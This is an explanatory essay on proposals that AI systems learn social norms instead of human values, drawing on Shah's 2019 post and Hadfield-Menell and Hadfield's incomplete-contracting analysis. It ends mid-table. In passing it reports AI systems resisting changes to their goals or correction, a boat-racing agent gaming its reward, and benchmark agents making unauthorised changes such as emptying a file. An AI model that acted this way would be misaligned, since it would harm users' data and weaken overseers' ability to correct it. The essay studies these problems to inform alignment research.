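# Teaching AI systems to follow human social norms instead of learning human values

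## What does it mean to learn norms instead of values?

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people want. Much of its early theory assumed that a system would first have to learn human values, meaning what people care about and how much they care. In 2018 and early 2019, several researchers proposed the smaller task of learning social norms, the shared rules of acceptable conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. An AI system would follow these rules while doing whatever job it has. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield defended the idea more recently in *Alignment is social* (2025). She argued that AI systems should align with the changing normative systems of human societies, and that extracting people's values and embedding them in a machine is the wrong model.

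Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to clean the living room and then leaves for work. The *alignment target* is whatever the robot's behaviour ought to match. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats a list of candidates that the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up in 2020: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can require different behaviour. Pushing every loose object into a cupboard would follow the instruction, but the owner probably intended the room to be fit for guests. The owner may prefer to keep the half-finished jigsaw on the table. Throwing out the cigarettes next to it might be in their interests, and if they value privacy, the robot should not read the letters it tidies away. Norms are not on Gabriel's list, but *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) treats socially enforced norms as a separate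 candidate, alongside values and moral judgments. Whoever picks a target still has to find out what it contains and keep up when it changes.

### Learning values

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, so that an agent can choose the outcome with the highest number. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

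A designer might give a cleaning robot a score of 10 for a clean room by noon, 9 for a clean room by evening, and −20 for a clean room with a broken vase. Fast cleaning finishes by noon but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase, while slow cleaning takes until evening and carries no such risk. Fast cleaning is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on average, and slow cleaning is worth 9, so the robot cleans slowly. If the designer forgot about the vase, any clean room by noon would score 10. The robot would then choose fast cleaning, 10 to 9, and break the vase one time in ten. Small errors like this are one reason Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, thought it unlikely that anyone could write down a good specification just by thinking hard.

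In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores actions in the situations where they occur, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward an agent seems to be pursuing from the agent's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 1998 and to a paper by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. The machine learns from demonstrations, which record successive situations and what the demonstrator did in them. In the notation of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, the result is a function R: X × U → ℝ, which assigns a real number to every pair of a state in X and an action in U. For a cleaning robot, a state could be the positions of the robot, the dust and the furniture,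 and an action could be to lift, wipe or turn left. A typical method starts from a guess at R, computes how someone pursuing that reward would behave, and adjusts the guess until this behaviour roughly matches the demonstrations.

Copying behaviour would be simpler than learning a reward function, but a robot that copied the path its owner took while vacuuming would drive into any chair that had moved since. With a reward function, it could plan a new path around the chair. Ng and Russell also thought that the reward function was often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior", which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes as one of their motives. The drawback is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

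A separate choice is how much of what people value the machine should learn. *Ambitious value learning* means learning a utility function for human values good enough that a powerful AI could safely maximise it. In Shah's account, the hope is that a machine more capable than people could use this function to make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah first treated this as a problem of definition and allowed impractical means, including unlimited computing power and data from a person placed in any simulated world and given fake memories to match. *Narrow value learning* means learning what people want in a limited task or setting, without trying to capture everything they value. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, put most IRL work in this category.

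A household robot that uses narrow value learning finds out that its owner wants the jigsaw left alone and the windows open while it vacuums. One that uses ambitious value learning has a model of everything its owner, or all of humanity, cares about. If it concluded that the owner would be happier in a smaller flat, it might sell the sofa.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the distinction a little differently in *ambitious vs narrow value learning*. In Christiano's version, ambitious value learning covers a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, which an AI could go on pursuing after the person's death. Narrow value learning covers everyday subgoals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A robot that merely imitates its owner is a narrow value learner under Shah's definition but arguably not under Christiano's, since it need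 not learn any goals. Christiano suspected that narrow value learning would achieve more than it first appears to, because "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is itself a subgoal that a machine could learn. But Christiano also noted that sufficiently clever machines will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of, and that it is unclear whether learning everyday subgoals is enough to keep those plans in line with what people want.

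### Two definitions of a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people expect of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), which she co-wrote, a rule for some type of situation is a social norm if enough people in a group prefer to follow it on two conditions. For example, flatmates may have a rule that they wipe down the bathroom after using it. Each flatmate must believe that enough of the others do so (an *empirical expectation*), and that enough of the others think she ought to and may make trouble if she doesn't (a *normative expectation*). How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

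Without the norm, a flatmate who thinks only of their own convenience would most like to leave the bathroom for the others to clean. If everyone reasons like that, nobody cleans, although they would all rather share the work than live with the dirt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On Bicchieri's account, the norm changes the game because a person who holds both expectations would rather clean along with the others than shirk while they clean. There are then two stable outcomes, in which either everybody cleans or nobody does, and which one the flatmates get depends on what they believe about each other.

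In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) define social norms as "community-based evaluations of behavior". The community classes some acts as good and others as bad, and expects any representative member to agree. Sanctions enforce these judgments. A *sanction* is any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion or punishment.

Hadfield and Weingast use a small model to explain why enforcers need a common classification. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can profit by cheating either one. The seller is deterred only if both buyers would stay away for a round after a wrong. But each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating, and the two cannot confer. They can punish together only if both use the same public classification and each knows that the other does. The classification must also class as wrong the conduct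 each buyer objects to, often enough to make boycotts worthwhile for both. Hadfield and Weingast built the model to explain law, but people who enforce unwritten rules also need others to join them.

The sharpest disagreement in this literature is over whether a norm needs sanctions. They are optional in Bicchieri's definition. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, leave them out of theirs because some community might have a norm that it never needed sanctions to uphold. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, hold that there is no "ought" behind a common pattern of behaviour if reward and punishment do nothing to explain why it is common. The two views are closer than they sound, since a group that has never had to punish anyone may still be ready to object to a violation. Most of both views can be accommodated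 by defining a social norm as a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, upheld by the reactions of a group.

### Laws, habits, preferences and morals

Laws and norms both classify behaviour, but Hadfield and Weingast distinguish laws by the fact that an identifiable person or organisation does the classifying, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. No such authority set the norm that a cleaner should not browse through the owner's drawers while dusting them. Norms are therefore harder to look up than laws, and harder to change on purpose because there is nothing to amend.

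Habits and preferences can be as widespread as norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that they would do so whatever they expected of others. Malle, Bello and Scheutz observe that many people take milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but do demand that others queue for the coffee. A robot that only counted how often people did things would miss this difference.

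Values such as fairness or dignity apply across many kinds of situation, while a norm prescribes what to do in a particular one. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. The household robot would also face norms that differ from room to room. For example, its job includes opening cupboards in the kitchen but may not include opening them in the bedroom.

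Moral truths, if there are any, do not depend on what a group enforces. The encyclopedia entry describes a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. People gradually stop expecting honesty from each other, and the norm of honesty probably disappears. Someone who still refuses to steal is then acting on moral conviction, because there is no norm left to follow. Conversely, groups have long enforced norms that discriminate against women and minorities, so the fact that a group has a norm does not by itself make the norm right.

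### Where norms and values come apart

A driver can value safety without caring which side of the road to use. For this driver, a safe encounter with an oncoming car might score 1 and a head-on crash −100. The score is 1 if both cars keep left or both keep right, and −100 if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Because the two safe options score the same, the driver has to rely on the local norm to choose between them. A driver who crosses from France to Britain has to change sides without changing values.

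Bicchieri would call this rule a convention and keep "social norm" for cases like the bathroom, where people are tempted to let others do the work. Once drivers expect oncoming traffic to keep right, self-interest is enough to make them do the same. Other writers use "norm" more broadly. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the side-of-the-road rule as an example of a norm that formal law sometimes records. The broad usage suits the AI case better because a machine driving in traffic has to keep to the correct side whichever label applies.

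A machine that knew only the driver's values could still avoid a crash by watching the other cars and keeping right as they do. But it would keep right only when it calculated that doing so best served those values. On an empty road at night, with a smoother surface on the left, it would move over. A machine that follows the norm would stay on the right, so other people could predict its behaviour without knowing how it had weighed the road surface against the risk.

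Knowing the norm reveals little about what the driver wants. A driver who keeps right could be going anywhere, in a hurry or not. Similarly, the rule about drawers excludes some ways for the household robot to tidy the room, but it doesn't show whether the owner minds dust more than clutter. To learn that, the robot still needs instructions or some narrow value learning.

Norms can even differ from what nearly everyone in the group privately thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Researchers call this pluralistic ignorance. A system that learned from the landlords' own attitudes would learn that unmarried couples were welcome, while one that learned from what landlords expected of each other could well pick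 up a restriction that none of them personally supported.

### The value learning series of 2018

The Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, launched in autumn 2018. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, announced that it would carry daily posts from three series, including one on value learning that Shah was compiling. Ambitious value learning was then close to the default. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, described it as the "traditional" agenda of AI safety research and as almost the only way forward for anyone who pictures AI as pursuing long-term goals. In early posts in the series, Christiano and Stuart Armstrong cast doubt on it by arguing that even a complete record of how a person would behave does not reveal their values, because it does not separate goals from mistakes. Shah told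 a commenter that ambitious value learning was "probably not what we should be aiming for". In January 2019 the series turned to narrow value learning and then, on 20 January, to the idea that AI systems might follow human norms.

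## What did the proposal of 2018 and 2019 say?

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) called it "commonplace to assert" that autonomous agents will have to follow social norms and laws. Two months later, Shah's short post *Following human norms* (20 January 2019) added the argument that AI systems might avoid catastrophe by learning the norms people live by, even if they never learn what people value.

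### Why Shah gave up on utility functions

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had entered the field little more than a year before, believing that the task was to infer the correct utility function and have a machine optimise it. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he said he had changed his mind, largely because people's values depend on their circumstances. Someone may believe in equality today and so think everybody should have one vote. But if people could run as software, one person could make millions of copies of themselves and decide every election. Hardly anyone has thought about what equality should mean in such a world. A utility function inferred from today's behaviour would therefore be a poor guide to it, and Shah expected a machine that optimised the function over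 the long term to go wrong in ways nobody could predict.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked why the machine could not keep updating the utility function as people changed. Shah saw two difficulties. A machine that maximises its current utility function has a reason to stop anyone from altering that function, because it would then no longer pursue its current goals. It might also have made irreversible changes to society before people changed their minds. Shah thought there might be a middle ground, such as a machine that remains uncertain about the function, but he preferred to aim for systems that do what people want at the moment and change along with them.

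Shah mentioned norm following as one way to achieve this. People have norms against murder and theft, but also against much smaller things. For example, he said he often thought it would be fun to break a glass in a restaurant, but people rarely do it. A system that inferred and followed such norms might behave acceptably and still help develop new technologies, which people would check and deploy. He called this a "pretty new line of thought" and said he did not know whether it would work.

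### The argument step by step

The post starts with a more modest goal than building an AI system that does exactly what people want, which would require researchers to solve value learning. For now, it is enough that no AI system makes a mistake so bad that people can no longer learn and build better systems. Steady progress should then lead to systems that do what people want.

Shah next divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. A household robot has to learn to vacuum a carpet, but also not to vacuum up the pieces of the jigsaw. Shah expected ordinary AI research to keep making progress on what to do. That seems likely, since nobody will buy a robot that can't clean. He argued that catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what *not* to do, so safety research needs to make progress on that.

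Humans have to solve the same problem. Children learn not to litter, take other people's things or say certain things in public, and adults count on each other to know such rules. Someone who hires a cleaner does not tell the cleaner not to smash the vases on purpose. Shah drew here on Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who argue in their work on incomplete contracts that people interpret every agreement against a background of unwritten norms. If AI systems could infer and follow those norms too, they might avoid catastrophe.

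The first step relies on people noticing smaller mistakes and correcting them. This is reasonable when a robot breaks a vase, because the owner complains and the manufacturer fixes the robot. It is less obviously reasonable for harm that builds up slowly without anyone breaking a rule.

Shah blamed catastrophe on systems that do not know what not to do, but a system could know a norm and still break it, just as most thieves know that they shouldn't steal. The remedy therefore has to include *following* norms as well as inferring them. Shah suggested two research directions, scaling up narrow value learning and training machines to join unfamiliar teams. Both are mainly ways for a machine to find out what the norms are, and they do less to explain what would make a powerful system keep to a norm that got in its way.

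### People in charge, with values left for later

In Shah's success story, humans stay in charge of the overall direction of the future and AI speeds up progress. People use AI systems as tools to make better decisions and invent better technologies. Shah wrote that the result would look like "superhuman intelligence" from the perspective of 2019. For example, a laboratory might ask such a system to find a new antibiotic. The system might search through compounds far faster than any chemist could, but it would report its findings and let the people responsible decide whether to start a trial.

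People might still want an AI that colonises space and optimises it according to their values without supervision. Shah answered that they could build it later, after taking a period of reflection to figure out what their values are and then solving the alignment problem for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Shah's plan lets people build a powerful AI before they answer the hardest questions about values. The introduction to the *Value Learning* series presents ambitious value learning as a way to avoid catastrophe, but that approach needs the answers first, and a wrong one could be fatal. People should also be better placed to answer the questions later. Shah had said in the podcast that people's values do not extend well to situations they have never experienced, so it would be better to let them live with new technologies for a while and then find out what they value.

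Shah compared his story to Comprehensive AI Services, a future that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed as an alternative to a single all-purpose AI agent. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) describes a world in which specialised AI services compete to perform different tasks. Together they can do anything, including developing new services, but none of them pursues a grand goal of its own. The review adds that such a world would not necessarily be safe, since other risks might be greater even if the traditional ones were smaller. Norm-following AI would not necessarily be safe either, because people who remain in charge of very capable tools can still use them badly.

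### What Shah did not claim

Shah wrote that norm following would not by itself produce an AI system aligned with human values. A robot can respect every household norm and still clean the wrong room. He claimed only that norm following is plausibly sufficient to avoid catastrophe.

Shah contrasted this with the view of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who argued that norm following will be *necessary* for aligning AI with human values. Neither claim implies the other. Norm following could be necessary for alignment and still fail to prevent a disaster along the way, and it could keep people safe for the time being even if some later method of learning values made no use of norms. An example of norms failing in an emergency would therefore count against Shah's claim but not against Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's.

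Shah argued that norms are probably easier to learn than values in the ambitious sense, because people don't know their own values but do seem to learn their society's norms fairly well. He said this was not an argument that norm following is easier than other approaches, such as *corrigibility*. In the 2020 review, a corrigible AI is roughly one that does not try to deceive people, asks them when it is uncertain, learns about their preferences and shuts down when they tell it to.

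Corrigibility and norm following can require different behaviour. If a household robot's owner told it to open a flatmate's letters, it might obey if it were corrigible only towards its owner, but it would refuse if it followed norms. But the norms people have for one another don't cover off switches, so a norm-following robot would let its owner turn it off only if it had also learned some norm about how machines should behave.

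Shah treated norm following as one option among several. *Alignment Newsletter 38*, summarising the 2018 podcast, suggests building an AI system that is corrigible or follows norms, instead of one that maximises a function. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), Shah said that success in research on getting AI to do what humans want would look like corrigible behaviour, but admitted that there was no good account yet of how to achieve it. The 2020 review mentions that learning norms instead of values becomes possible once AI systems learn by interacting with people, but calls the interactive approach computationally difficult and in need of more research.

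### Prohibitions, constraints and groups

Shah included norm following in a series on value learning because he thought the same techniques might be useful, but he did not think it would count as narrow value learning. In a comment under the post, one reader separated three ideas that Shah's contrast between norms and values had combined.

One claim in the proposal is that norms tell people what not to do. A commenter compared this to the distinction between negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, and positive rights, such as the right to be helped when injured. Most norms are negative, but some are positive. The commenter agreed that prohibitions probably matter more for preventing catastrophe, and expected most learning techniques to be able to pick up both kinds. Another reader pointed out that doing nothing can also be an action, since a robot that stands still in a doorway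 traps whoever is in the room.

Another idea is that norms leave many courses of action open. Call a complete plan for what to do in every situation a *policy*, π. A reward function gives each policy an expected total reward J(π), and an ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the policy with the highest J. Norms, in the simplest case, only divide policies into those that break a norm and those that do not. If N is the set of policies that break none, the norms give no reason to prefer one member of N to another. The household robot may start in the hall or in the kitchen, and it may vacuum before or after it dusts. To choose, it needs a task as well:

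maximise J(π), where J measures success at the task, subject to π ∈ N.

Suppose the quickest way to clean the flat takes 40 minutes but involves emptying a flatmate's drawers onto the floor, while the quickest policy in N takes 55 minutes. A robot that maximised speed while following the norms would take 15 minutes longer than one that only maximised speed. The commenter considered this the most important feature for AI, because most of the field's methods look for a single best policy.

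The remaining idea is that norms belong to groups. The commenter suggested that people realise their values partly by constructing norms. For example, the rule about which side of the road to use helps keep drivers safe. A machine that learns this rule directly does not have to work out which side a safety-minded population would have chosen. Another reader liked the proposal because it avoids having to combine many people's values into one set. If one flatmate wants quiet from ten o'clock and the other from midnight, a value learner has to decide how much weight to give each of them. If they have already agreed on eleven, a norm learner only has to find that out.

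Shah agreed with the distinctions and said that researchers could study each idea separately. They could learn constraints and feed them into constrained policy optimisation, a training method that seeks high reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. They could also train many agents together and see whether norms emerge, as researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning were already trying to do. But he was "a lot more optimistic" about research that tackled all three ideas at once, because he thought they interact. He thought prohibitions and open-ended constraints were very tightly linked, and conceded that researchers could probably study both without a group.

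That concession matters because only part of the argument depends on the norms belonging to a group. The claim that catastrophe comes from not knowing what not to do would apply equally to prohibitions that a robot learned from a single owner. Shah relies on the group when he argues that the problem is soluble, since his evidence is that people manage to learn the norms of their society. The group also determines whose prohibitions the machine learns. A robot that learned only from its owner would have no reason to leave the flatmate's letters alone if the owner habitually read them.

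Shah himself named several pitfalls. Powerful AI may change technology so fast that norms have to change quickly too. Norms may rule out so many options that norm-following systems cannot compete with less restrained ones. It is not obvious how to express norm following as an optimisation problem, which makes it hard to combine with current methods. And a sufficiently intelligent system pursuing a goal will probably find the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option that is closest to the forbidden one but not covered by the prohibition.

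## How do people fill the gaps in an incomplete instruction?

Shah's argument about the cleaner and the vases drew on a comparison between machines and hired workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that designing a reward function is much like drafting a contract, and that both always leave something out.

### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

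A *principal-agent problem* arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. For example, a homeowner wants a plumber to mend the boiler properly, while the plumber might like to finish early and charge for the whole day. In theory, a *complete contingent contract* would solve the problem by setting the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent always did best by doing what the principal wanted.

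Real contracts leave out what to do in many situations that may arise, which makes them *incomplete contracts*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagined an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas, and the seller does not intend to deliver any if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons for gaps in contracts to reasons for gaps in rewards. The table below applies these reasons to a household robot.

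| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | Designers can't either, so there are side effects | Nobody thought of the jigsaw |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much | The designer knows that some rugs are fragile but doesn't code for them |
| A court could not observe or verify the matter | No known technique can teach it | Nobody can measure "fit for guests" |
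| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The first version only vacuums |
| The parties leave disputes to a judge | Designers leave some decisions to a third party | The building manager decides when the robot may use the lift |
| Someone gains by hiding information or staying vague | Designers withhold information in training, or a system protects its current reward | The designer hides which rooms are simulated, so that the robot learns what also works in real ones |

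Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that the match in the last row is loose, since designers and machines do not bargain over rewards the way people bargain over contracts. The other rows support their main observation, that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore plan for gaps.

### What economists do about the gaps

Contract theory studies how to write agreements that work tolerably well even though they are incomplete. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 economics prize for their work on it, which the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) describes as showing how contracts help people deal with conflicting interests. Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. To explain this, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent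 Analyses* that when workers have several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between test practice and creative problem-solving. Pupils need both, so if the teacher spends *t* hours on test practice, their learning is worth *t*(10 − *t*). The teacher cares about this learning but also earns a bonus of *b* for each hour of test practice, because it raises the test scores. The teacher then maximises

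*t*(10 − *t*) + *bt*,

which gives *t* = 5 + *b*/2 for bonuses up to 10. With no bonus, the teacher spends five hours on each activity and the learning is worth 25. A bonus of 4 raises test practice to seven hours and lowers the value to 21. With a bonus of 8, test practice takes nine hours and the learning is worth only 9. A bonus could still pay for itself if it persuaded a lazy teacher to work longer, so the best contract may include a small one.

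Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out that designers often mistake several tasks for one. Getting coffee, for example, also involves not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than they could, because accommodating other drivers is harder to reward. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), an interview from the same month, Hadfield-Menell summarised many of these results with Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes an objective.

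This advice works less well for machines than for teachers. The teacher in the example cares about problem-solving even without being paid for it. A teacher who cared only about the bonus would spend all ten hours on test practice, however small the bonus was. A car with no reward for considerate driving is in the same position, so rewarding speed less will help only if something else rewards consideration, even unreliably.

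Ownership is another way to deal with gaps, because an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Economists found that it can be best to give ownership to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect joint profit. Sometimes that means selling the firm to the agent, who then gains from everything that makes the firm more valuable. The equivalent for a machine is a reward that reflects the wider effects of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a social network might score its photo-tagging algorithm on advertising revenue, recruitment and bad publicity as well as on the tags. Google's algorithm had labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. But fully selling the firm to a machine would mean giving it the true human utility function, which brings back the problem of ambitious value learning.

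Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also drew some more speculative lessons for machines that might resist correction:

- An agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed boss may overrule the decision. Close human oversight could therefore make a machine less useful.
- Correction costs a badly aligned machine more than a well-aligned one, so a willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. The number of requests would prove little, since a machine could ask only about decisions on which it already agreed with people.
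- People may have to compensate a powerful machine for giving up its old reward function, much as a builder charges extra when the client changes the plans. The first reward function affects how much this costs, so designers should choose it with later changes in mind.

### The boxes and the vase

These remedies adjust the reward or the machine's relationship with the people in charge of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought legal scholars offered a deeper lesson, which they explained with an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded for each one. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function gives the vase no value, so the robot knocks it over.

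Now suppose the owner hires a worker on the same terms. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't cover vases, because there were none in the room when she was hired. When the vase appears, she still walks around it.

She does so because the contract includes, besides its written terms, an *implied term*, an unstated condition that becomes part of an agreement through law, custom or shared understanding. Under this implied term, breaking the vase has bad consequences for her. The owner may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel guilty or incompetent.

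If she earns £1 a box and the detour means eight fewer boxes over the day, the written terms alone would give her a reason to knock the vase over and earn the extra £8. If she expects the breakage to cost her £100, she is £92 better off walking around it. The robot's reward function includes the £8 but not the £100.

Implied terms protect the worker too. The owner cannot lock her out and then complain that she didn't finish the job. Because both expect courts and custom to fill the gaps fairly, they can agree on a short contract without trying to foresee everything.

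A designer who learned about the vase could penalize breaking things or changing the room at all, but the second penalty would also apply to moving the boxes. If the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then supposed that the vase was sacred and that the patients believed breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The worker has to figure out what the people around her would condemn, and in a hard case she may need a lawyer or a court to tell her.

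### A machine that can read any community's norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build machines that can predict how a community's normative structure, "whatever its content", would respond to an action. By normative structure they meant a community's norms and laws and the ways it interprets and enforces them. The machine would also have to give negative weight to actions it expects the community to condemn. Knocking over the vase would then reduce the box-carrying robot's reward, even though its designer never mentioned vases.

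They considered this a separate research programme from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm emerges from interactions among many people. Preferences may even be a product of norms. The worker who seems to prefer an intact vase may only be anticipating how others would react. A machine that inferred her preferences from her behaviour could mistake a local rule for her personal taste, and expect her to behave the same way in a place with different rules.

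One passage seems to conflict with Shah's proposal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote that they did not mean embedding a community's particular norms and values into the AI, which they thought "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". Shah read this as an objection to researchers *defining* the norms, not to machines *learning* them. As evidence, he quoted the later sentence about reading normative structure "whatever its content".

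Shah's reading is probably right, but the vase example suggests a further restriction. A rule never to break a vase would fail in the medical emergency, whether a programmer wrote it or a robot learned it from a hundred living rooms without emergencies and then stopped learning. The machine needs to keep learning what the people around it would condemn. Hadfield has since argued that static documents such as constitutions are not enough either.

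### Necessary for alignment, or enough to avoid catastrophe?

While Shah thought *following* norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claimed that *reading* them, and counting violations against an action, is necessary for alignment. They called this a conjecture in the body of their paper but concluded that alignment will "inevitably require" it. They kept both wordings in a shorter version (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), which they presented a week after Shah's post.

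They argue that rewards always have gaps and that people fill such gaps by consulting norms. It does not quite follow that machines must do the same, because a robot could stop and ask its owner whenever it was unsure. But a robot can interrupt too often, and in the Future of Life Institute interview Hadfield-Menell gave the example of Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word in the 1990s. Clippy always went away when people told it to, but it offered help so often that it became a joke. To ask only when it matters, a robot needs some idea of what people would mind. This makes it plausible that a *useful* robot has to read norms to some extent, though not that every safe one does.

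A robot that smashed the sacred vase because it misread the community would not be aligned with the people there. But its mistake would not be evidence against Shah's claim, since people could still correct the robot and build a better one.

### Does the comparison with a worker hold?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that a worker has her own interests while a machine gets its goals from its designer, but they thought that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward departs from what people want. A larger worry is that economists have mostly studied agents who are no cleverer than their principals. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argued in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that the findings do not transfer easily to AI, partly for this reason and partly because the models are brittle. Their argument counts against borrowing specific results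 about bonuses or ownership. It weakens the claim about gaps less, because that claim only requires that designers cannot foresee or specify everything.

Workers also have reason to fear sanctions, while machines may not. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, points out that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, and doubts that institutions would reliably catch powerful AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, noted that AI agents still lack the legal identity that lets courts hold people and companies to their contracts. The options they discussed include registering each agent to a person who answers for what it does and letting AI agents hold assets that a court could seize.

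Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context", but argued that people also punish themselves. Adam Smith described the ability to see one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and even very young children object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned. Designers could give a machine something similar by assigning a loss to any action the machine predicts a community would judge wrongful.

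This is a good reply as far as motivation goes. The loss depends on what people would think of the action, whether or not they find out, so the robot would walk around the vase even in an empty house, while a worker who feared only punishment might not. People also keep agreements for reasons other than fear. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) mentions research that treats contracts as a way to coordinate, and a machine could use norms for that purpose without fearing anything.

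But the designer still has to choose the size of the loss. If it is too small, the robot will break the vase to save time, and if it is too large, the robot may refuse to break the vase for the trauma patients. The prediction can also be wrong. A machine that gets more reward whenever its model of the community wrongly predicts approval has an incentive to look for such errors, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

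The worker's other advantage is common sense. Language models have learned a great deal about human customs from text, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) said that the implications of incomplete contracts for aligning them were still underexplored. In tests, agents built on these models often miss implied terms. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models simple requests with unstated requirements. For example, an agent asked to forward an email thread to a new supplier should first remove internal comments about pricing. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had discarded scenarios that all the models they tried could pass.

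*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer coding agents on what amounts to the vase problem. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it runs again. One agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues had picked tasks on which weaker agents caused harm, so the rate of harm in everyday work is probably much lower.

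*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports fewer violations in a test of 11 models on email, calendar and ticketing tasks, even though each task contained a trap. When the request was clear, 4.1% of the successful runs included a change that the user had not authorised. Other requests were ambiguous, such as one to forward an email when two had the same subject line. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but 38.8% of the time they changed something without asking.

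## Would following norms prevent a catastrophe?

An agent that empties the wrong file does limited damage, and its owner can restore a backup. Far more capable systems might make mistakes that are impossible to undo. Shah thought norms could prevent the worst of these mistakes even if a system had a poor idea of what people value.

### What a maximiser does outside the data

Suppose a household robot disinfects the kitchen with *x* capfuls of bleach a day. Bleach kills germs, but as the robot uses more, the fumes get worse faster than the kitchen gets cleaner. Let the true value to the household be 10*x* − *x*². This value peaks at 25 with 5 capfuls, falls to zero at 10, and is negative beyond that.

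The robot doesn't know this formula. It has only watched people who used between 0 and 3 capfuls, and it has inferred that the worth is 7*x*. Within that range the estimate is good. The error is (10*x* − *x*²) − 7*x* = *x*(3 − *x*), which is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 2.25 halfway between them. Beyond 3 capfuls the two formulas soon part ways:

| Capfuls | Worth according to the robot | True worth |
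|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 12.75 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 |
| 7 | 49 | 21 |
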